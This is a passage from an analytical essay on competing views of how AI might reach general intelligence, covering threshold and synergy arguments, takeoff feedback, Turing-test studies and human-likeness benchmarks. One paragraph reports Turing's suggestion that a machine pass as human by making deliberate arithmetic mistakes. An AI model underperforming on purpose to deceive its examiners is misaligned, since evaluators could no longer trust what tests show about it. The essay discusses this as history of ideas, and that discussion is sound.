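The evidence on original strategy is weaker. OpenAI's system used the same broad approach to Navier–Stokes as Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on related problems with a language model's help. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports Buckmaster's remark that "almost nobody" else was pursuing that approach, and that OpenAI began after hearing rumours of a rival effort. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help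 of Claude!*, calls the achievement amazing but stresses that Alpöge guided Claude for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. His point about guidance is fair for that proof but does not apply to every proof from that period.

The proofs also don't show that text alone is enough, because developers now train their models further on problems with checkable answers, rewarding whatever reasoning works. A model trained this way can find methods that aren't in any book.

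The criticism that has held up best is that AI contributes few new ideas. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes mathematicians who accept the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof as correct but can learn little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. The way it is written may be to blame, and it may still lead to useful ideas. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence so far that AI can come up with powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics.

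In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about physics. They sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. AI has produced examples of the first two, including weather forecasts and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but their table has a question mark for the third. They attribute this pattern partly to human choices, since many of the best-known systems are built to predict well and are not rewarded for simple theories. If so, the gap could close when developers change what they reward.

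### Ten tasks and the year 1911

Marcus and Miles Brundage turned their ten tasks into a bet at the end of 2024. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. Seven of the tasks are within reach of competent people:

- follow a new film and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
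- write short biographies without inventing facts
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write 10,000 lines of code without bugs, for a customer who isn't an expert
- convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, all with little or no human help. AI must succeed at eight tasks, so it has to manage at least one of these three, which puts the bar well above ordinary human ability. On the last of the seven, Live Science reports that AI systems have formally verified two Fields Medal-winning proofs, but the task covers arbitrary proofs, not two chosen ones. The bet also allows any kind of AI. A system with many symbolic tools could win it for Brundage, so the outcome will be better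 evidence of how general AI has become than of what made it general.

At the Delhi summit, Hassabis proposed a test of whether AI can invent, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain* reports that today's systems would fail.

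Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models have no mechanism for abduction, the kind of reasoning that proposes a new explanation. He distinguishes it from deduction, which applies a rule to a case, and induction, which draws a rule from many cases. Einstein could not have reached his theory's starting assumptions by induction, because he had too few observations, or by deduction, because deduction begins from assumptions. Given those assumptions, a modern language model could plausibly work out their consequences. Zahavy thinks it would need a physically consistent model of the world to reach the assumptions themselves, a view close to LeCun's.

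A 1911 cutoff makes the jump smaller than it sounds. Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. The mathematics of curved spaces was also available. A system limited to work published by 1911 would start with the central physical idea and most of the tools, but would have to connect them and find the equations. Patel has suggested a much harder version with a cutoff of 1700. Failure would be difficult to interpret in either case, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity.

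Researchers have begun to build the models that such a test requires. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late for Hassabis's question, because the text can include relativity itself. They found that the model, whose training text predates digital computers, could solve some simple programming problems when given a few example programs and up to 100 attempts at each problem.

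Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is a separate problem, because one modern footnote in an old book could reveal the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check that uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can recall events from after its cutoff, later text has leaked into its training data. But a weak model may recall nothing from any period, so its failure to recall later events proves little. A model small enough to train on the surviving text of 1911 might also fail for lack of data, regardless of its capacity for invention.

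### Whether narrow AI can find what is missing

Patel had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities. He still thinks so, but on 13 November 2026 he said he expected the gap to close sooner than he had thought. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

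Mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel accepts Ord's point that AI has mostly solved problems that people had already posed, but notes that it still solved a Millennium Prize problem. He thinks this limitation will matter even less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company will use a recipe that makes training cheaper even if nobody knows why it works. He also cites METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its own use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

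Unlike the gradualists, Patel still thinks something is missing, but he expects narrow systems will soon be good enough at research to find it. One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of research is defining a target that a system can't game. Patel answered that good targets exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters a new game. His answer is convincing for those abilities but less so for the one he finds missing in an AI video editor, because that ability takes months to show and depends on one employer's taste.

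Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects progress to take longer. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave AI around a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI can keep speeding up AI research while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed.

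Suppose each round of improvement doubles the speed of research, and the first round takes 12 months. If each new round needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the rounds take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. Nobody has measured how much the work grows from round to round over a long enough period. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for much confidence in the accelerating case. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project who took the other side, puts its probability above 50% and expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear once AI does the research.

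Erdil's caution does not depend on the view that AI lacks an essential ingredient, and his near-term forecasts are bold. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control a robot to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

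## The view that intelligence appears only when enough parts work together

On the threshold view, every part needed for intelligence may already be familiar, and the difficulty is getting enough of them to work together. Someone who holds this view can expect AI to disappoint for years and then improve abruptly, without believing that it lacks an undiscovered component.

Ben Goertzel, who leads OpenCog, a project to build a general AI, came to this view through the practical problem of measuring partial progress. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, observed that researchers broadly accept several tests for a finished human-level system, such as earning a university degree under the same rules as other students, but that nobody had a convincing way to tell whether a system was 25% or 50% of the way there.

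### Ten components

Goertzel and Wigmore ask the reader to suppose that human-level AI needs ten critical components. A system with all ten would perform at human level, one with eight would be badly impaired, and one with six or seven might hardly be able to do anything. They don't believe there is an exact list of ten, and they expect different designs to need different parts. A design that needed only seven might be just as crippled with five.

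They call this dependence cognitive synergy. Goertzel's later paper *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defines it more exactly, as a relationship in which mental processes help one another when they get stuck. Suppose a planner has to choose among ten options at each of ten steps. It faces ten billion possible plans, too many to examine one by one. A memory of similar occasions can't plan by itself, but if it rules out all but two options at each step, the planner has only 1,024 plans left to examine.

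Human cognition offers some support for this view. Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, commented under the essay that planning depends on several processes at once, so testers can show that a brain-injured patient plans badly but struggle to tell which process has failed. But brain damage also provides evidence against the strict version of the view. Goertzel and Wigmore suggest that two-thirds of a human brain may not be much use, yet some patients who have lost language can still play chess and compose music.

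### Why a half-finished system might fail every test

Even with synergy, partial progress might be measurable, because a weak general system could still earn a low but informative score. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore add a stronger claim, "tricky cognitive synergy". They suppose that for any single task, someone can write a fairly simple special-purpose program that beats a system with six of the ten components.

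One of their examples is a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. One team might submit a general system with six good components, while another submits a program written only for making coffee. If the claim is right, the coffee program wins, although it is no closer to general intelligence. The same applies to any other task the examiners choose, so neither a high score nor a low one shows how much progress a team has made towards a general system. Adding more tasks doesn't help, because the second team can write a program for each and bundle them together.

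The argument depends on special-purpose programs being easier to build. Goertzel and Wigmore give a plausible reason: a component of a general system has to work with many other components as well as solve its own problem. In OpenCog, they found that fitting a process into the whole system usually took more work than preparing a similar one to run alone.

They conclude that developers shouldn't worry much about a lack of impressive early results. This conclusion favors a project with few results to show, though they insist that they would celebrate a good measure of partial progress. But a design that will never work also produces no impressive early results, and a funder can't use their argument to distinguish it from one that will eventually work.

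In the discussion below the essay, Goertzel described one exception, a test in which examiners would set a wide variety of unannounced tasks so that nobody could write a program for each. He predicted that most general systems would do very badly on such a test until they were nearly complete, then make a large jump, and then improve steadily. So the claim that no test can work applies only to tests whose tasks developers can prepare for.

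Goertzel still looked for ways to measure progress. He co-wrote *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which adopted a pragmatic goal for tracking it, but in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) he still called measures of partial progress controversial and problematic. Google DeepMind is more optimistic. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a scheme for assessing AI on one mental ability at a time and a public competition to build the tests.

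### The arithmetic of many parts

The calculation for the clerical job also illustrates a threshold if we replace steps with parts. If a job needs ten independent parts and each works with probability p, the chance that the job succeeds is p to the tenth power.

| Chance that each part works | Chance that the whole works |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising every part from 50% to 80% adds only 11 percentage points to the whole, while the smaller improvement from 80% to 99% adds about 80. Steady progress in the parts therefore produces a sudden rise in the whole. The threshold view shares the gradualists' account of causes but predicts abrupt results, so a chart showing smooth progress in one component is not evidence against it.

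The formula also shows why the threshold view is easy to confuse with the missing-ingredient view. If nine parts work 99% of the time and the tenth only 10%, the whole succeeds about 9% of the time. Raising the tenth part to 99% increases that to about 90%. An observer might think the developers had found the missing ingredient of intelligence, when they had only improved the weakest of ten ordinary parts.

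Real systems may have a less sharp threshold, because the formula leaves out the mutual help between parts that Goertzel considers central to synergy. Suppose each part fails 20% of the time, but another part makes up for half of those failures. Each part then effectively works 90% of the time, and the whole succeeds 35% of the time instead of 11%.

### Small changes in behaviour, large changes in mechanism

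The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought the problem went deeper than missing or unreliable parts. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), a set of mailing list posts, he drew on the study of complex systems, in which many simple units interact and produce patterns that nobody can work out from the rules for a single unit.

His example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next turn if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules can produce "gliders", small patterns that move across the grid, and "glider guns", which produce an endless stream of gliders, even though none of the rules is about movement. Loosemore doubted that any equation could take the rules as input and give all the regular patterns as output,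 which would mean that people have to find the patterns by running the game.

He thought the same was probably true of minds. A designer who wants a machine that reasons logically may build it from small logical units, but the whole machine need not behave like its units. He presented this as a serious risk.

In a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's essay, Loosemore described the problem using two imaginary maps, one of every possible mechanism and one of every possible behaviour. Engineers hope that a small improvement in behaviour requires only a small change in mechanism, so that they can keep adjusting a system until it works. Loosemore expected many places where a short move on the behaviour map would require a long move on the mechanism map. A team that reached such a place would keep making small adjustments without making progress or knowing why.

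Evolution produced the human mind by trial and error, so there is at least one region of possible designs where small changes do lead to improvement. Loosemore concluded that designers should stay as close to the human design as possible and start from what psychologists know about thinking. Goertzel agreed that the problem was real but thought careful design could get around it.

The success of neural networks is strong evidence against Loosemore's conclusion. Training makes a huge number of tiny changes to a network's connections, each expected to improve the output slightly. That could not work if better behaviour usually required a large change in mechanism. Language models started far from the human design and still improved. But Loosemore was right on another point, because no one derived the abilities of these models from the rules for a single unit. Researchers learned what a model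 could do by building and testing it, much as players of the Game of Life discovered gliders.

### From weak to strong generality

Yudkowsky argues that a system approaching a threshold, with 19 of 20 necessary ideas, may have far less than 95% of the effect. He also has reasons to think that a system could go from weak to strong generality quickly once it reached the threshold. A general ability applies to many fields at once, so an improvement in it doesn't have to be repeated for each field. People, for instance, can do vastly more than chimpanzees with brains of a similar design. Once a design works, developers can also run it on 100 times as many chips, whereas nobody can enlarge a human brain a hundredfold.

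The third reason is feedback. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares AI that builds better AI to a nuclear chain reaction. A chain reaction grows or dies out depending on its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A reaction that starts with a million neutrons has about 43 left after 1,000 generations if the factor is 0.99, and about 21 billion if it is 1.01. The physics is the same in both cases, and an engineer can move from the first to the second by adding a little more uranium.

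The comparison shows that an abrupt change doesn't need an abrupt cause, but it can't show where AI stands. Erdil, for example, in effect doubts that the factor will stay above one for AI research. The supplement says that nobody knows where the thresholds are. It suggests that a model three or four times larger might be enough, as a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, or that AI might need a new architecture and a decade of science. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, equivalent to more than four threefold increases. It was much more capable but nowhere near human level, so size alone is a poor guide to when a threshold will come.

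### Language models as a test case

Large language models are hard to reconcile with the threshold view because they were useful, and general to a degree, long before they reached human level. GPT-4 roughly fits Goertzel and Wigmore's ten-component example. In *A Definition of AGI*, it scored zero on four of ten broad abilities: reasoning about new problems, storing long-term memories, vision and hearing. In the example, a system with six parts out of ten should hardly be able to do anything, yet millions of people used GPT-4 to write, translate and program. The comparison is loose because the ten abilities come from human psychology and are not components of a machine. Even so, it's hard to interpret the example in a way that predicts GPT-4's usefulness.

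The claim about special-purpose programs has held up less well, and "for any single task" was too strong. These programs still win at some tasks, such as chess, but general models solved the Navier–Stokes problem before any simple program did, and those models still had no lasting memory.

A defender of the threshold view can reply that language models seldom work alone. The person using a chatbot remembers last month's work, notices when an answer makes no sense and decides what to do next. In the earlier calculation, a system with nine parts at 99% and a memory at 10% finished about 9% of jobs. If a person supplies the memory at 99%, the two together finish about 90%. The system is then very useful as an assistant, even though it would be nearly useless as a replacement for that person. Repairing its memory would hardly change the share of jobs it finishes with a person's help, but would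 raise the share it finishes alone about tenfold.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, used the same fact to argue against thresholds. He said that people fill in whatever AI can't do, so AI's effect on the world should grow smoothly. This holds as long as people remain part of the work. But the threshold view is mainly about what AI can do without people, and Ngo's argument gives much less reason to expect that to change smoothly.

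*A Definition of AGI* supports part of the defender's reply. It compares intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest component. Developers compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by letting it process a large amount of text at once. The paper predicted that this workaround would fail on tasks needing days or weeks of accumulated context, but OpenAI's 88-hour run on a mathematics problem has since shown that a system can work for days, at least in mathematics. Each successful workaround makes a sharp threshold less likely, because it shows that a strong part can compensate for a weak one.

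### Making the view testable

Some versions of the view are almost impossible to test. The essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* treats general intelligence as binary, so that a system either has it or doesn't. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, a comment defending the essay, adds that outward behaviour can't clearly distinguish a weak general intelligence from a very capable system that isn't generally intelligent. The comment also lists what would count against the binary view, including more varied mental abilities among animals and people who generalised less well. But these are facts about the past, so no future AI result could count against the view in the same way.

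Another comment on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* suggests that there may be a threshold that AI passed long ago. Even a computer with a single type of instruction can, in principle, run any program. Further improvements come from speed, memory and better programs. If general intelligence is similar, the threshold is at a low level of ability and progress beyond it is gradual.

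*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) offers a more promising approach by combining the same ten scores in different ways. An ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is lowered more by weak scores, and a harmonic mean is lowered even more. GPT-5 scored 58% with the ordinary average, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean.

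The 16% is partly an artefact of how Fourati handled GPT-5's zero for memory storage. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with a tiny positive number. Using 1% instead would have given a geometric mean of about 39%. Fourati's comparison with an imaginary successor to GPT-5 is more informative. The successor differs only in scoring 30% for memory storage. On the published scores, that change raises the ordinary average by three points but raises the harmonic mean from zero to about 49%.

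Researchers could test these methods by giving several AI systems whole jobs to do without human help and seeing which way of combining the scores best predicts how many jobs each system finishes. The result would support the gradual view if the ordinary average predicted best, and the threshold view if one of the stricter means did. Fourati took a first step by noting that a summary of the stricter scores, 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, was closer than the average to the models' results on hard reasoning tests. But that compares two models on two different tests, and the same percentage may not mean the same thing on each.

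Defenders of the threshold view would have to name the parts before seeing the results, or they could explain any failure by adding another part. Aguilera Briones credits the ten-ability scheme with protection against this kind of adjustment, because psychologists drew up the list in advance and nobody can quietly narrow it to suit a particular system.

Researchers can also weaken one part of a system and measure how much its performance drops. ARC Prize did something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Astra's best score was more than a third lower in the harness that didn't let it keep its earlier reasoning, which is a large loss but not the collapse we would expect if intelligence had a strict threshold. ARC Prize's unfamiliar games also resemble the unannounced tasks that Goertzel recommended, and its description of Astra's result as a "step-function change" fits his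 forecast of a large jump. However, ARC Prize's tasks are all games, and Goertzel asked for tasks of different kinds.

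## The view that likeness to humans is the wrong measure

The gradual, missing-ingredient and threshold views are all about how machines might reach human-like intelligence. People who hold the fourth view think likeness to humans is the wrong measure of progress. They see intelligence as many abilities that can vary separately, and human intelligence as one particular combination of them, so they think a machine could become far more capable without getting any closer to that combination.

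### People as one point in a larger space

Human limits partly shape how people think. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) lists limited memory, slow processing, narrow senses and a reliance on tools and other people. A language model learns under very different conditions, with an enormous memory for text and little experience of acting in the world, so we have no strong reason to expect it to have the same mix of strengths.

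Csaky proposes treating each system as a point in a space of abilities, measuring competence by the point's distance from zero and human-likeness by its closeness to the point representing people. For example, if the only abilities were language and planning, and a typical person scored 6 and 8, that person's competence would be the square root of 6² + 8², which is 10.

| | Language | Planning | Competence | Distance from the person |
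|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| System A | 8 | 6 | 10 | 2.8 |
| System B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8.9 |
| System A, both scores doubled | 16 | 12 | 20 | 10.8 |

A and B are as competent as the person, but B is much less human-like. When A's developers double both of its scores, A becomes twice as competent but almost four times as far from the person, so someone who tracked only human-likeness would think A was getting worse.

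The proposal's results depend on the units chosen for each ability. If the testers scored planning out of 100 instead of 10, planning would far outweigh language in both measurements. They could avoid this by scoring each ability according to how much people vary in it, as IQ tests do, but then people would be the unit of measurement again. The competence figure also doesn't show that B can't plan at all, and critics find the same fault in averages.

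B's abilities are extremely uneven. AI researchers often call uneven abilities "jagged", and GPT-6 Astra is a current example, since it scored far higher on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games than on automating multi-step workflows.

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that AI looks uneven because people use themselves as the standard, and that people are uneven too. Measured against a language model, an ordinary adult would look very odd, able to load a dishwasher but not to read a long novel in a minute. This is a fair point about the standard, but the unevenness still matters in practice because employers have designed most jobs around abilities that people tend to have together. One gap can keep a model from doing a job even if it is superhuman at the rest.

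*Beyond the Imitation Game* predicts that the differences between people and AI will grow. It argues that a system able to explore freely and change how it thinks could form its own goals and change within hours, while people change over generations, so comparisons with people would become less informative. This is speculation about future systems. The essay's claim that current models can't change strategy when they meet something unfamiliar is hard to reconcile with Astra's success in new games.

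### Turing's imitation game

Turing's 1950 proposal started from a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then imagined a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) treat this comparison as the pass mark in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. Many people instead use Turing's remark that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes, but Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000.

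Turing anticipated this view's main objection, that a machine might think very differently from people. He considered the objection strong but thought it wouldn't matter if a machine did well at the imitation game. The game can therefore provide evidence that a machine is intelligent, but little evidence that it isn't. Turing also expected a well-designed machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect sums would give it away.

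In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and pick the human. The interrogators picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of games, well above the 50% expected from guessing, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that they picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%, slightly more often than GPT-4o at 21%.

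The high scores depended on a prompt that told the models to play a young, introverted person who used slang. Without it, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and Llama 38%. The prompt didn't change either model's connections, so the same model could pass or fail depending on its instructions. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making human mistakes, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

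Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result when they removed the time limit. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, taking about 14 minutes on average. When the researchers ran Turing's original game, with a man and a woman, interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games. By Turing's standard, a machine would therefore have to fool interrogators about 57% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo did so 3% of the time.

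Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes, but their evidence is weak. Longer games were no more likely to end in a correct answer. They also report that when Jones and Bergen extended their games to 15 minutes, interrogators still mistook GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games. The choice of model and prompt could explain the difference just as well, since GPT-4-Turbo is an older model and its prompt asked for formal language and answers of no more than two sentences.

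Scientific American reports that GPT-4.5 got little news coverage when it passed the Turing test, and cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" whenever machines cross them. Chess, for example, lost much of its prestige as a test of thinking after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hofstadter's complaint is reasonable against anyone who accepted Turing's test until a machine passed it. But the effect of the prompt is a reason to doubt that the test measures intelligence, whether or not anyone has changed their standards.

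Wellyanto and colleagues made the imitation game harder by asking a machine to imitate a particular person. Their system drew on ten years of one researcher's messages. Friends and colleagues of the researcher picked the system over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance. This harder game is probably a worse test of intelligence, because a person's sister who is good at mimicking them could beat a much more intelligent stranger.

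### Imitation across six tasks

Machines can resemble people in ways other than conversation. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues), a study from Gabriel Kreiman's group at Harvard Medical School, compared people and machines on six tasks, using 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents. In the language tasks, participants wrote captions for pictures, gave the first word that a cue brought to mind, or held a conversation. In the vision tasks, they named a picture's main colour, listed three things in it, or looked around it. For the last task, a camera tracked people's eyes, and the AI agents generated a sequence of points where a person might look.

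The researchers then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. Human judges saw an answer or a whole conversation and decided whether it came from a person or a machine. The researchers summarised the results as "imitation detectability", the average of the rates at which judges correctly identified human answers and AI answers. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect detection gives 100%.

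| Task | Human answers recognised | AI answers recognised | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% |

Human judges did little better than guessing on any task, but the conditions favoured the machines. Judges couldn't ask questions, and they may not have known what to look for in the eye movements. When the researchers laid the same eye movements over the wrong pictures, judges did no better than chance.

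In a live version of the conversation test, judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 and identified the machine every time. GPT-3.5 sometimes said it was an AI. Judges could also ask technical questions about chemistry or physics, which it answered more easily than most people can, so its knowledge helped judges detect it. Judges made some mistakes with a version of Llama 3 without safeguards, but they became more accurate as the conversations got longer.

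The AI judges were often better than people. One simple program recognised 72% of human captions and 83% of AI captions without seeing the pictures. Much of its advantage came from training on more examples than the human judges had received. When the researchers trained it on the same number, it did worse than people on captions.

Which machines seemed human also depended on whether a person or a program was judging. BlenderBot, an older chatbot from Meta, was the hardest for human judges to detect and the easiest for the program. In conversations between two machines, human judges took BlenderBot for a person 67% of the time, slightly more often than they recognised real conversations between people (64%).

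Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability to imitate people barely correlates with standard measures of AI performance. Their main evidence comes from the caption task, where the model GIT beat the model BLIP on the standard caption scores, but BLIP was better at passing for human. Judges recognised only 37% of BLIP's captions as machine-made.

The conclusion is broader than this evidence, which covers one task and a small number of models. In the object task, the model that judges most often took for human also did very well on standard measures. The standard caption scores, BLEU and CIDEr, also measure a kind of likeness to people, since they compare a caption's wording with captions that people wrote. The study therefore compared two kinds of human-likeness and found that they gave different results. This complicates using "human-likeness" to track AI progress, because even a one-sentence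 caption can be human-like by one measure and not by another.

An imitation score would be a poor guide to progress. BlenderBot scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5, a much more useful model. Once judges are guessing, further improvement can't raise the score. The fourth view predicts that, as AI improves, greater ability will still not reliably bring greater likeness to humans. This view would be less plausible if the most capable models were consistently the hardest to detect, across many tasks and without special prompts.

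### Official answers that people don't give

A test of human-likeness must be based on what people actually do, and many benchmarks aren't. Ying and colleagues first examined ten benchmarks in an early version of their study, with 240 participants and 300 questions. On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the official answer, and for about 27% of the questions, fewer than half did. Agreement was somewhat higher in the later version, which covered nine benchmarks, but on average nearly a third of people still disagreed with the supposed human answer.

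The official answers were also too clear-cut. About 58% of the ratings in the earlier version fell between 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale, while most official answers corresponded to 0 or 100. In the later study, many people said they were confident in their middling ratings. For example, they thought a remark was slightly ironic, rather than being unsure whether it was ironic.

Suppose 60% of people think an action is permissible, 40% think it isn't, and a benchmark records the majority view as correct. A model that always answers "permissible" gets full marks despite showing none of the human disagreement, while one that answers "permissible" 60% of the time, as people do, scores 60%. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the whole spread of a model's answers with that of people's answers.

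They also warn against treating a pass on a famous psychological test, such as the Sally–Anne test, as proof that an AI has a human ability. In that test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Children who understand false beliefs say that Sally will look in the basket. Psychologists have used some 220 tasks and measures to study how people understand other minds, and this test covers only a small part of that ability. A language model's training data probably also includes the test and its answer.

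Ying and colleagues want researchers to measure human-likeness better. Their work counts against existing benchmarks and many claims based on them, but these faults do not show that human-likeness is the wrong thing to measure.

### Studying AI like infants and animals

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, proposes studying AI without assuming that it works like a human adult. In a December 2025 talk, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, she argued that AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Those psychologists can't assume that a correct response means what it would mean in an adult.

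Mitchell's written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, includes the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official investigation in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed, and giving him more sums of the same kind would never have revealed this.

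Few claims about AI abilities get as much scrutiny as one finding about babies, which shows how long it can take to rule out other explanations. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a wooden shape try to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down, and almost all the infants later reached for the helper. In 2012 other researchers noticed that the climber had bounced at the top, but only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the preference disappeared. The original team disputed this, and in 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

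Mitchell and Martha Lewis applied the approach to letter puzzles, such as what "pqrs" should change to if "abc" changes to "abd". GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on these puzzles. When Mitchell and Lewis rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. The models were early ones, so the result supports the method more than any conclusion about current AI.

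Mitchell's group also asked people and three 2025 models to explain their answers to simple puzzles with coloured grids. When they got a puzzle right, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. In the remaining cases, the models sometimes relied on the numbers that stood for colours in their version of the puzzle. A score based only on correct answers would not show these differences.

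Someone who holds the fourth view could object that the intended rule is the human rule. The models received grids of numbers, so looking for patterns in the numbers was sensible. Mitchell cares about the difference because people need to predict how AI will behave in situations that people have shaped, and a system that uses different concepts may fail where nobody expects it to.

The same method can also show that a score is too low. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes described the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid and drew the wrong answer. Psychologists make a similar distinction when a baby doesn't search for a hidden toy. The baby may know the toy is there but be unable to coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

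### The case for a human yardstick

Defenders of comparisons with people can point out that nobody has a good replacement. People are the only agreed example of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't mention people, but nobody can calculate it, so researchers have to choose a limited set of tasks, and they naturally choose ones that matter to people. Excelling in countless environments that no one cares about would be a strange reason to call a machine more intelligent than one that could run a hospital.

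To do human work, AI also has to meet the demands of that work. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of such work, and money has depended on whether a system meets that definition. Scientific American reports that under an October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The panel could hardly do that without comparing the system with human workers.

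This argument is strong support for measuring whether AI is human-level, but much weaker support for measuring whether it is human-like. Ying and colleagues accept that weather forecasting and predicting protein shapes don't require human-like AI. They think likeness matters more when people have to work closely with a system, because people can more easily predict a partner that reasons the way they do. It also matters when researchers use AI to simulate people in social science.

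A human baseline becomes less useful once AI passes it. If every model beats every person on a test, researchers can't use the human score to judge which model is better, and no human score exists for a problem that no person has solved. They then have to compare AI systems with one another, or measure how much time and money each needs to produce the same result.

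## Whether human intelligence itself arose gradually

Gradualists and people who expect a leap both cite human evolution. Gradualists point to the unbroken line of ancestors that connects people to much simpler animals, while those who expect a leap point to how little a chimpanzee can do compared with a physicist.

In *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, a chapter of *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin called the difference between human minds and those of the higher animals "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He thought the difference was large, and imagined an ape admitting that it could not solve a mathematical problem or reflect on God. But he thought the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape was even larger, yet living species fill it with countless gradations.

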